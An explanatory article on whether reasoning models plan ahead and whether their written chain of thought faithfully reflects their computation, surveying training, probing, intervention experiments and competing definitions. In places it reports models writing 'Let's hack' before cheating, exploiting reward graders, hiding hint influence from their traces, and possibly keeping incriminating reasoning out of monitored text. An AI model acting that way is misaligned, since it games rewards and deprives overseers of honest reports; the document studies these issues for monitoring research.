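# Planning in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models and Whether the Written Reasoning Is Faithful

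## How a reasoning model produces text, and where a plan could be held

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. When a user asks it to solve an equation or repair a program, it first restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and sometimes switches to another approach. Researchers call this written working the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. OpenAI's recent GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's R1 all work this way.

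Traces often contain plans, such as a remark that the model will deal with the even numbers first and then the odd numbers. Such remarks raise the question of whether the model works ahead, as a plan implies, or only writes the kind of sentences people write when they plan. A second question is whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A plan might exist in the text, in the numbers inside the network, or in both, and the two might not match. Understanding how requires knowing roughly what happens between one word and the next.

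### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Unfaithful" might become "un", "faith" and "ful". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main steps. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building reasoning models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 such layers.

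The vectors inside the network are called activations. They exist only while the network processes a particular text, and they hold what it has computed about that text so far. The network's weights, by contrast, are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text.

After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. Software picks that token according to the probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

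Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer as input. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to the notes a person jots down during a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then reads it as part of the next step. Within the network, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that written tokens are the only path by which information can get from later layers back to earlier ones.

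The activations behind an earlier word remain available after the model has written that word. When a layer processes a new token, it can use what entered that same layer at every earlier token. This matters for planning because something the network computed while writing one word can affect a word forty places later, even if no word in between mentions it.

The number of layers limits how much work one pass can do. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, stress that a single pass cannot decide to carry on until some condition is met, whereas a model that writes down partial results can take as many steps as the problem needs. (How far hard problems force a model to write is part of the dispute in the next section.)

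Fortune (2026) reported in September, following the technology publication The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth". This design sends activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token, instead of once through a fixed stack. According to Fortune, part of the reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses this design, though OpenAI has not confirmed it, but doubts that it hides much reasoning, because a model with repeated layers still writes an ordinary trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In both Fortune's and Raschka's accounts, Astra still produces one token at a time.

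### What "one token at a time" leaves open

A language model produces all its text by the procedure above, including the trace, the answer, and any plan written in either. The model could still look ahead, because the procedure doesn't limit what the computation behind each token can be about. For example, to choose correctly between "a" and "an", the network needs some information about the next word before writing it. If information about a word ten or fifty places ahead would help to choose the current one, training could favour a network that computes it.

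The network may also have no plan. Each token narrows down what can sensibly come next, and a long run of locally sensible choices may produce a paragraph that looks planned. Because the two processes can produce exactly the same text, researchers need to find out whether the computation behind a token already represents something further ahead, how far ahead it is, and whether that representation affects what the model writes on the way.

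### What the training rewards

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reasoning training comes later and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and its weights are adjusted, based on an automatic score, to make successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes the company's training recipe in detail.

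DeepSeek started from a model with no special training in reasoning and produced a first version called R1-Zero. The reward had two parts of equal weight. One was for a correct final answer, which a program could check against a known solution or by running code. The other was for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. DeepSeek placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. It chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

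For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that all 16 attempts have the right format, and that 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the trace, so a trace that misdescribes how the model reached the correct answer gets the same advantage as an accurate trace that reached it.

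This was enough to change the traces a great deal. As R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work. Longer responses and rechecking spread because attempts that contained them ended in correct answers more often, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the activations because training shapes both mainly through their contribution to a rewarded result.

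There are exceptions. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. A later training stage used a safety grader that evaluated both the reasoning and the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that training can also affect the trace indirectly, since largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and pressure to write pleasing answers may therefore affect the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos.

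None of these pressures rewards the trace for describing the computation accurately. Such a reward would be hard to design, because grading accuracy would require knowing what the computation was. Traces may still become accurate as a by-product, if those that describe the real computation are also the ones that lead to correct answers. Raschka expects training on checkable answers to remain the norm and counts Astra among the models that companies train this way.

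### Who gets to read the trace

The trace is the same kind of text as the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher shows this with an open OpenAI model. In its output, special tokens mark where the reasoning and the final answer start, and a simple program uses them to send the two parts to different places.

Users of the leading commercial models seldom see the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, says that the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and that the company does not expose them, though users can request a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw text, and that many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. A summary may omit or smooth over the passages that matter, so it is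 poor evidence of what the model wrote, let alone what it computed. Outside researchers who need the raw trace therefore depend largely on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or on the companies' own publications.

### Written plans and hidden plans

Take an invented example. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5 but not of both, and the trace reads:

> I'll count the multiples of 3, count the multiples of 5, and add the two. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Wait, numbers like 15 and 30 are in both lists, and the question leaves those out. I need to count the multiples of 15 and subtract them twice. There are 6 of them, so 53 − 12 = 41.

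The first sentence is a written plan, meaning a statement in the trace of what the model will do next or how it will approach the problem. The second sentence carries it out. The model then changes course, starting with "wait", as changes of course often do in real traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, found that "wait" and "alternatively" frequently signal that the model is reconsidering. A second written plan follows, and then the arithmetic that completes it.

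Even this very explicit trace omits much of the computation. The text gives 53 as the sum of 33 and 20, but the network did the addition in its activations during the forward passes that produced "53", and no sentence describes how. Something in the network also led it to open with the plan "count the multiples of 3" rather than, say, listing all the numbers, and the trace gives no reason for that choice.

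A hidden plan would be a representation in the model's activations of a later word or step, which influences what the model writes before reaching it. Many papers call this latent or implicit planning. In the example, the activations might already have represented the need to subtract the overlap while the model was writing its first sentence, and this might have led it to count the two lists separately so that it could correct the total later. The model would then have written "wait" some time after the overlap was first represented. The text is equally consistent with there having been no such representation until the model wrote "wait".

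The two sorts of plan can affect later text by different routes. Once the model has written a plan, its tokens are input to every later pass, and anyone with access to the trace can read it. A hidden plan works through the stored activations, and through the words it has already helped to choose. A model could have either sort without the other. It could also write one plan and follow another. (What exactly should count as planning is itself in dispute, and a later section takes up the competing criteria.)

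### How researchers look inside

Researchers mostly use two kinds of tool to look for hidden plans, and much of the disagreement in the field arises because people draw stronger conclusions from the first kind than it can support.

A probe is a small model trained to predict one piece of information from another model's activations. To test the story about the overlap, researchers could collect a thousand traces on counting problems, record the activations at the end of each opening sentence, and note whether the model later subtracted an overlap. They would train the probe to predict the subtraction from the activations, then test it on traces not used in training. If it predicts well, the information was present in the activations before the model wrote anything about overlaps. This result is less informative if the subtraction can be predicted from the question alone. For example, if every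 problem with the words "but not of both" ends in a subtraction, the probe may only have learned to detect those words.

Even a probe that does better than such guessing shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use it, in which case removing the information would not change the output.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change whose downstream effects they can observe. They might weaken the pattern that the probe detected, or replace it with activations from a problem that has no overlap, and then let the model continue writing. If the model now adds the two lists and stops at 53, but still does other arithmetic correctly, it was relying on that pattern. Researchers need to check the other arithmetic because a crude enough change to the activations will disrupt almost anything.

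Researchers can also intervene on the text. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's trace and restarted the model from the altered version. The model could not distinguish the altered version from its own writing. In the example, they could change "33" to "34", delete everything after it and let the model continue. An answer of 42 would mean that the later steps used the written number. If the model answered 41 instead, the right count would have come from somewhere else, perhaps a silent recount or an answer the network already held.

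Tests of this kind bear on whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers use several competing criteria for what that requires. A trace can be correct in every line and still be unfaithful. For example, if the model had seen this question in its training data and recalled 41, the counting above would be correct but would not describe how the model got the answer.

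## Three views of what the written reasoning is

Researchers generally agree that models answer hard questions better when they write a trace first, but they disagree about why, and about what a reader can learn from the text. Some hold that on hard problems the model does its reasoning in the trace, so a reader can see the reasoning there. Others hold that the reasoning happens in the activations and that the trace shows only part of it. A third group holds that the words have no meaning a reader can depend on, even when they help the model.

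### On hard problems, the trace is the work

The argument starts from the fact that the number of layers limits how many steps a network can do in sequence in a single forward pass. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the whole calculation has to fit within those layers. The network also does a vast amount of work in parallel, but that doesn't help with every problem.

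Many helpers can share the work of adding a thousand numbers. They could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500 sums in pairs, and reach the total after ten rounds. But suppose the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, square that remainder, and repeat this for a thousand rounds. Mathematicians know no general shortcut to the last remainder, so each round has to wait for the one before, and extra helpers are no use.

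A model that runs out of layers partway through such a chain can write down its intermediate result, and the next pass can continue from there using all the layers again. The chain can then grow as long as the trace does. Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, describe the trace used this way as working memory and conclude that a model must use it for any task with enough serial steps.

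In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the number of layers limits how many serial steps the model can perform without a written trace. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. The claim that particular problems, such as repeated squaring, need long chains rests on well-known but unproved conjectures about computation.

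*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, this chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Longer texts hardly raise these maximums; doubling the length adds eight operations for the smallest model. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve a standard mathematical version of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

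The limit depends on the architecture. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a similar measure has grown slowly across open models and mostly tracks the number of layers. Designs that carry unreadable internal states from one token to the next could raise the limit enormously. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a more basic worry from Geoffrey Irving, one of Korbak's co-authors. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low, and he thinks a limit in the hundreds is effectively no limit.

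None of this guarantees that people can read what the model writes, since the model could store its results in a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect readable text because models learn to write by predicting human language and tend to keep using words as people do. They note that models often write something like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that traces were one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

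Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further. For its July 2026 article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, had needed tools outside the trace. Bubeck replied, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." He added that anyone could check because OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

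Korbak and colleagues claim less than Bubeck. They call the transparency of traces "fragile" because heavier reinforcement learning could pull the text away from ordinary English, and developers could train traces to look good. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, another co-author, wrote in September 2026 that monitoring of traces was "trending in a negative direction" for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives one reason for doubt, that recent models are increasingly able to do without a trace, but also reports that training can make traces more informative.

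### The trace is a partial report

Reasoning training does not reward a trace for being accurate, and alignment researchers at Anthropic see no specific reason why a trace must reflect the model's true reasoning process. They also question whether English words can convey every nuance of a neural network's decision. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team and also works at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably does not encourage faithful traces.

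Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add an argument based on the transformer's architecture. A trace presents steps one after another, but a transformer runs many computations in parallel. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a long division. Internally, it may be recalling the answer as a fact, recognising an entry in the 8 times table and calculating the quotient at the same time. The trace can follow at most one of these routes, so it leaves out the others, even if they did more to produce the answer.

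One route can also substitute for another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. If someone deletes that line, the model still answers 12 because it has other ways to reach the answer. The line is true and may even describe something the network computed, but the answer does not depend on it.

Sometimes the answer does not follow from the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model wrongly gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. The model never writes that it made a correction, so the 13 must have come from something outside the written steps.

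Interpretability research, which studies the activations directly, has found models using methods that they do not describe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The network combined a rough estimate, something near 36 plus something near 60, with separate features for calculating the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after the answer, whereas a trace comes before it, so the result is weaker evidence about traces than it first appears.

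Anthropic's later paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) fits the view more directly. It starts from the observation that people can describe and control some of their brain activity, while most of it happens without their awareness. The researchers found a comparable division in a language model. At any moment, its activations hold a small, changing set of words that name the concepts it is working with, and the model does not have to write any of them.

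On this view a trace can still be useful. Anthropic's alignment researchers do not consider monitoring traces pointless, and Barez and colleagues want developers to check traces against the model's internals rather than abandon them. They object to treating the text as an explanation. They estimate that 244 of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who reads a model's textbook justification for a diagnosis may not learn that the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case.

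Larger models might close the gap, but Barez and colleagues know of no clear evidence that their traces are more faithful rather than just more plausible. They expect the mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text to persist. They admit that much of the detailed evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B and may not carry over to larger ones.

### The trace has no dependable meaning

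Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, leads the group that rejects the words "reasoning" and "thinking" for this text. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They accept that these tokens improve answers, but doubt that the tokens lead to the answer by any logic that a reader could follow and check.

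A trace looks like reasoning, they argue, because the model learned from human text that is full of worked solutions, second thoughts and exclamations. DeepSeek's researchers made much of an "aha moment" in one of R1's traces. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. For the model, Kambhampati and colleagues reply, the only difference between the passes before and after "aha" is one more token in the input. (The network could have computed something important just before it produced the word. But the word alone is poor evidence of that, since the model has seen people write it countless times.)

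Before reasoning models appeared, Kambhampati (2024) proposed in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, so it can produce something new but can't guarantee that it is right. Kambhampati contrasts this with principled reasoning, which can establish from first principles that a solution is correct.

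To test whether GPT-4 searches for plans or retrieves them from its training text, Kambhampati's group gave it planning puzzles, such as working out how to rearrange stacks of blocks, then the same puzzles with the names of the objects and actions disguised. A program that searches for a plan does equally well on both. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block puzzles under their normal names, but its score collapsed when the names changed. We would expect this if it was retrieving plans, because disguised names match less of the training text. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old and had no reasoning training.

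Kambhampati has since extended the idea to traces. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati placed current models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and compared the trace to mumbling words to oneself to jog one's memory. The mumbled words only need to bring the right thing to mind. Kambhampati and colleagues express this as a condition on some extra text A that the model adds to a task T:

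P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training on checked answers teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task, but the condition does not require A to be true, relevant or readable. Text that means nothing to people can have a strong and specific effect on a model. For example, strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety training. The group also cites experiments in which models did well after training on wrong or mismatched traces. William Merrill, who co-wrote a study in which rows of dots replaced the written steps, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a trace is "meaningful in any sense".

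Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a trace makes sense, this may be a coincidence, so nobody should trust an answer because its trace is sensible. They think people should check the answer itself, and developers should be free to let models write whatever text helps them reach correct answers. They make an exception for commands that a model sends to other software, because the receiving program has to be able to interpret them.

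Original results are the hardest for the retrieval hypothesis to explain. A model could not have retrieved a proof that nobody had written before, such as the one on the unit distance problem. Kambhampati suggests that models learn what many kinds of step look like and combine them into something that software or people can then verify. If this regularly produces long, correct and new arguments, it is hard to say how it differs from reasoning.

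### Where the views are compatible

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, draws on all three views. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that writing a trace works, but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it is not useful and could be removed. Mitchell does not think faithfulness always matters. Biologists, for example, rely on AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, without knowing how it reaches its predictions. But when people can't easily check an answer, they need to know that the model was right for the right reason.

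The first two views conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yoshua Bengio co-authored both Korbak's paper and Barez's. Korbak and colleagues say that traces are incomplete, and that even on a hard task a trace could show harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. The necessity argument establishes only that some of the information the model needs must pass through the text.

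Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal trace from a faithful one. A trace is causal if changing its steps would change the answer. A faithful trace must also include the other factors that mattered to the answer. A model solving a long problem could write steps that it needs and still leave out why it chose them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava think that critics often confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a model that turns parallel computation into sequential text is bound to leave something out.

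Task difficulty explains some of the remaining disagreement. Researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into questions and found that models seldom mentioned them, but they note that the questions were too easy to require a trace, and the necessity argument does not cover easy questions. They concede that on harder tasks a model might be unable to keep its real reasoning out of the text.

Even Kambhampati's position is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorem, which shows that written tokens can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. The theorem doesn't require a token that looks like the number 53 to stand for 53. Korbak and colleagues expect useful tokens to be readable because models pick up habits from human text, but they worry that further reinforcement learning will erode those habits. Kambhampati and colleagues expect the same erosion. The two groups disagree about whether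 the ordinary meaning of the words contributes to the model's computation now.

### Where they part, and what each predicts

The counting problem in the previous section shows why experiments can fail to separate the views. If someone changes "33" to "34" in that trace and the model still answers 41, a defender of the necessity argument can reply that the problem was easy enough to solve without the written steps. A fair test needs a problem too long to solve that way. The choice of model also matters. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

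Not all of the predictions in the table come from the holders themselves. Some follow from their arguments.

| Question | The trace is the work | The trace is a partial report | The trace has no dependable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the activations represent later words or steps before the model writes them? | Yes, over short distances. Long plans have to go into the text. | Yes, and some of these plans never appear in the trace. | They need not. Retrieval can produce text that merely looks planned. |
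| If someone changes a written plan, does the model follow the new one? | Yes, on problems too long to plan silently. | Sometimes. It may return to the course that its activations already favoured. | The output may change, but not reliably in the way the new words suggest. |
| Does the model settle on its answer before the trace ends? | On easy problems, yes. On hard ones, only after it has written the steps the answer needs. | Often, and the rest of the trace then justifies the answer. | Possibly, but the apparent logic of the trace will not show where. |
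| Does the trace mention what influenced the answer? | Usually, if the influence has to pass through long reasoning. | Often not, even when the influence was decisive. | A mention may be a coincidence, so neither its presence nor its absence is informative. |
| Do errors in the written steps cause wrong answers? | Yes, when later steps build on them. | Some do. Others have no effect because the model has another route to the result. | Seldom, as long as the text keeps to a pattern the model learned in training. |
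| How much can a model work out without writing? | Only chains that fit within its depth, which has grown slowly. | A great deal, including work that affects answers on hard problems. | It depends more on how closely the problem resembles the training text than on the number of steps. |

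## What counts as a plan, and what counts as a faithful trace

Some of the disagreements in the table above are about definitions. Two groups could get the same results from the same experiment on the same model and still disagree about whether the model plans. One group may count the model as planning if a probe can decode a later word from its activations, while the other also requires evidence that the model uses this information. The word "faithful" causes more confusion, because researchers use it for at least five properties, and a trace can have some without the others.

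### Reading a later word from the activations

The weakest test of planning is whether a probe can predict something about text the model has not yet written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded a model's activations before it wrote the first token of a response. They trained probes on these activations to predict facts about the whole response, such as its length, which animal would appear in a story, or which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes beat chance on all six properties tested, which is enough to show "response planning" by the paper's definition.

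Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe can succeed where there is nothing to plan. Their example is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activations at 6, a probe could probably predict that the model will write 14 four numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, which it can do without representing 14 in advance. In an even simpler case, a model always writes the same word, and a probe could predict its output any distance ahead.

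They also repeated the story experiment. A probe predicted the coming animal from the activations of Llama-3 8B about as well as Dong and colleagues had reported. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change at all. One model had introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would suit many other animals, so they are not evidence that the model had planned to write about a fox. The result is not conclusive, because the choice might depend on several representations, and the researchers would have to change all of them.

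### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation of a later word as a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write that word at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job. If its activations already represent "accountant" at that point, and this representation causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant", the model has planned in both directions.

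"The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only the first condition. The activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the only word in between is "is", which the model would write whatever the capital was, so it has looked up a fact early without writing anything to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen take planning to mean working out which steps lead to a goal, so they don't count this as planning, though others might.

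Other groups define planning slightly differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) weaken the model's representation of a later word and count the case as planning only if the next token changes, at least one word on the way to the later word changes, and the later word disappears. If the representation matters only just before the later word, they call the process improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the later word is already in the prompt, since the model may be taking it from there, or if the intervention makes the model write nonsense. Their requirement is easier to check than Hanna and Ameisen's but proves less, since the words on the way can change even if the model didn't choose them to prepare for the later word.

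Different papers also use the same term to mean different things. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of a later word, which is close to what a probe detects. Planning counts as "successful" only if these representations also cause the later word and the words in between make it more likely. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) names the two kinds of evidence separately. A representation is "planning-compatible" if a probe can read a coming rhyme much better from one position than from others. That position is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activations there changes the rhyme. At the line break of a rhyming couplet, the largest model in each of three families had a planning-compatible representation, but only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active planning site. The other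 models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

### Preparation and by-products

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations might hold useful information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help with the next token but will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what is most useful for the next token, and this also happens to be useful later.

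Pre-caching can arise because of how training assigns credit. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position, and also the computation at the earlier positions from which attention drew information. This second adjustment is what encourages preparation. Wu and colleagues removed it in what they call myopic training, where the computation at each position improves only its own prediction. They then compared the errors of the two kinds of model:

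myopia gap = error of the best myopic model − error of the best ordinary model

A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching. A gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough.

To check that models can learn to pre-cache at all, they built a task that rewards it. A two-layer model read one random number at each position, and at some positions it had to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier to compute one at each position, before it is needed, and add them up later. Ordinary models learned to do this, and their error stayed below 0.1. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. On ordinary text, the gap between ordinary and myopic models was small at the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap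 grew with size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

This distinction does not match Hanna and Ameisen's. The early representation of Austin does not help predict "is", so it could be pre-caching, although it is not backward planning. The representation of "accountant" helps predict the very next token, "an", so even myopic training could produce it, but it clearly counts as planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Evidence that a model does little pre-caching is therefore not evidence that it does not plan.

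Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. The same weights run at every position, so a computation learned because it is useful in one place also runs where it has no use. They also tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can read upcoming words. In a small Gemma 2 model, the representations that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to a tool that predicts up to five tokens ahead. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Pre-caching was still important for writing well. Tiny models trained on children's stories had an error of 3.29 without it and 2.53 with it, although they learned simple grammar either way. So even when a model prepares for later text, that preparation may not be why a probe can read later words from its activations.

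### Five properties that go by the name of faithfulness

Papers on traces sometimes use "faithful" in conflicting ways. *FACT-E* (2026) defines one kind of faithfulness by whether the steps connect logically and whether what the steps state is correct. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its judges to assess faithfulness separately from correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that studies also differ in whether they apply the word to whole traces or single steps, and in what evidence they accept.

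A trace is causally relevant if changing it changes the answer. Nwadike and colleagues add that the answer should change predictably. In the counting problem, for example, replacing 33 with 34 in the trace changes the answer from 41 to 42.

Completeness is the further requirement of Barez and colleagues that the trace include every factor that mattered to the answer, though not every internal computation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define completeness mathematically, as one of three requirements. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

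- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads only the trace has little doubt about the answer
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so for someone who has read the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer
- necessity: A depends causally on C, which is causal relevance under another name

None of these implies the others. For example, a trace that contains everything needed to work out the answer is sufficient, but it is not necessary if the model never used it.

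Disclosure is narrower than completeness. It covers only whether the trace mentions that one known factor, usually a hint planted by researchers, influenced the answer. Researchers often test for disclosure because they know exactly what to look for. But as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, faithfulness about planted hints is not the same as faithfulness in ordinary reasoning.

Timing concerns when the model reached its answer. If the model had the answer from the start, a trace that seems to work towards it misrepresents the order of events. The answer is then a hidden plan, and the trace is the text leading up to it. Maar and colleagues interpret traces that justify a hinted answer this way, as both forward and backward planning. Under the stricter rules of Nainani and colleagues, this would be a "can't say" case, because the hinted answer is already in the prompt and the model can pick it up from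 there at any point.

A trace is logically valid if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another. Nwadike and colleagues treat validity as a separate goal from faithfulness, since a trace may show exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. Barez and colleagues are less clear. They say validity, which they call soundness, is not strictly required because the model may itself reason badly, but they also call their four criteria jointly necessary.

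### One question, three traces

Take an invented question. A coat costs 150 euros, and a shop takes off 20% and then a further 10% of the reduced price. What is the final price? The answer is 108, because the first discount brings the price down to 120 and the second takes off another 12. Suppose that a model gets this right. Researchers then add a line to the question saying that a colleague got 105, and now the model answers 105 after writing:

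> The discounts are 20% and 10%, which makes 30% altogether. 30% of 150 is 45, and 150 − 45 = 105.

A second, weaker model gets the question without the hint and writes the same words, because it has wrongly learned that successive discounts can be added together. The researchers then give this weaker model a hint of 108. It copies the hint, but its trace contains the correct calculation, 150 × 0.8 = 120 and 120 × 0.9 = 108.

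| Test | First model, hint of 105 | Second model, no hint | Second model, hint of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Passes. If researchers change "45" to "40" and let the model continue, it answers 110. | Passes, with the same result. | Fails. If researchers change "120" to "130", the model still answers 108 instead of 117. |
| Completeness | Fails if the trace has to include every important influence. | Passes. The mistaken rule that produced the answer is in the text. | Fails. The answer came from the hint. |
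| Disclosure | Fails. The trace does not mention the colleague. | Does not apply, as there is no hint. | Fails, for the same reason as the first. |
| Timing | Fails. If the model has to answer before writing anything, it already says 105. | Passes. The model reaches 105 only after it has written "45". | Fails. The model says 108 straight away. |
| Logical validity | Fails. The second discount applies to a smaller amount, so the two do not add up to 30%. | Fails, for the same reason. | Passes. |

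The second trace is faithful but wrong, and the third is valid but unfaithful. The first two have identical wording but get different results on completeness and timing, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful.

The first trace also shows that completeness can depend on the definition used. The trace is incomplete under Barez and colleagues' definition, because the hint, a colleague's figure, led the model to add the discounts, and this influence does not appear in the text. But it is complete under Jia and colleagues' definition, because a reader can tell from the trace that the answer will be 105. The hint affected the answer only by changing the written steps.

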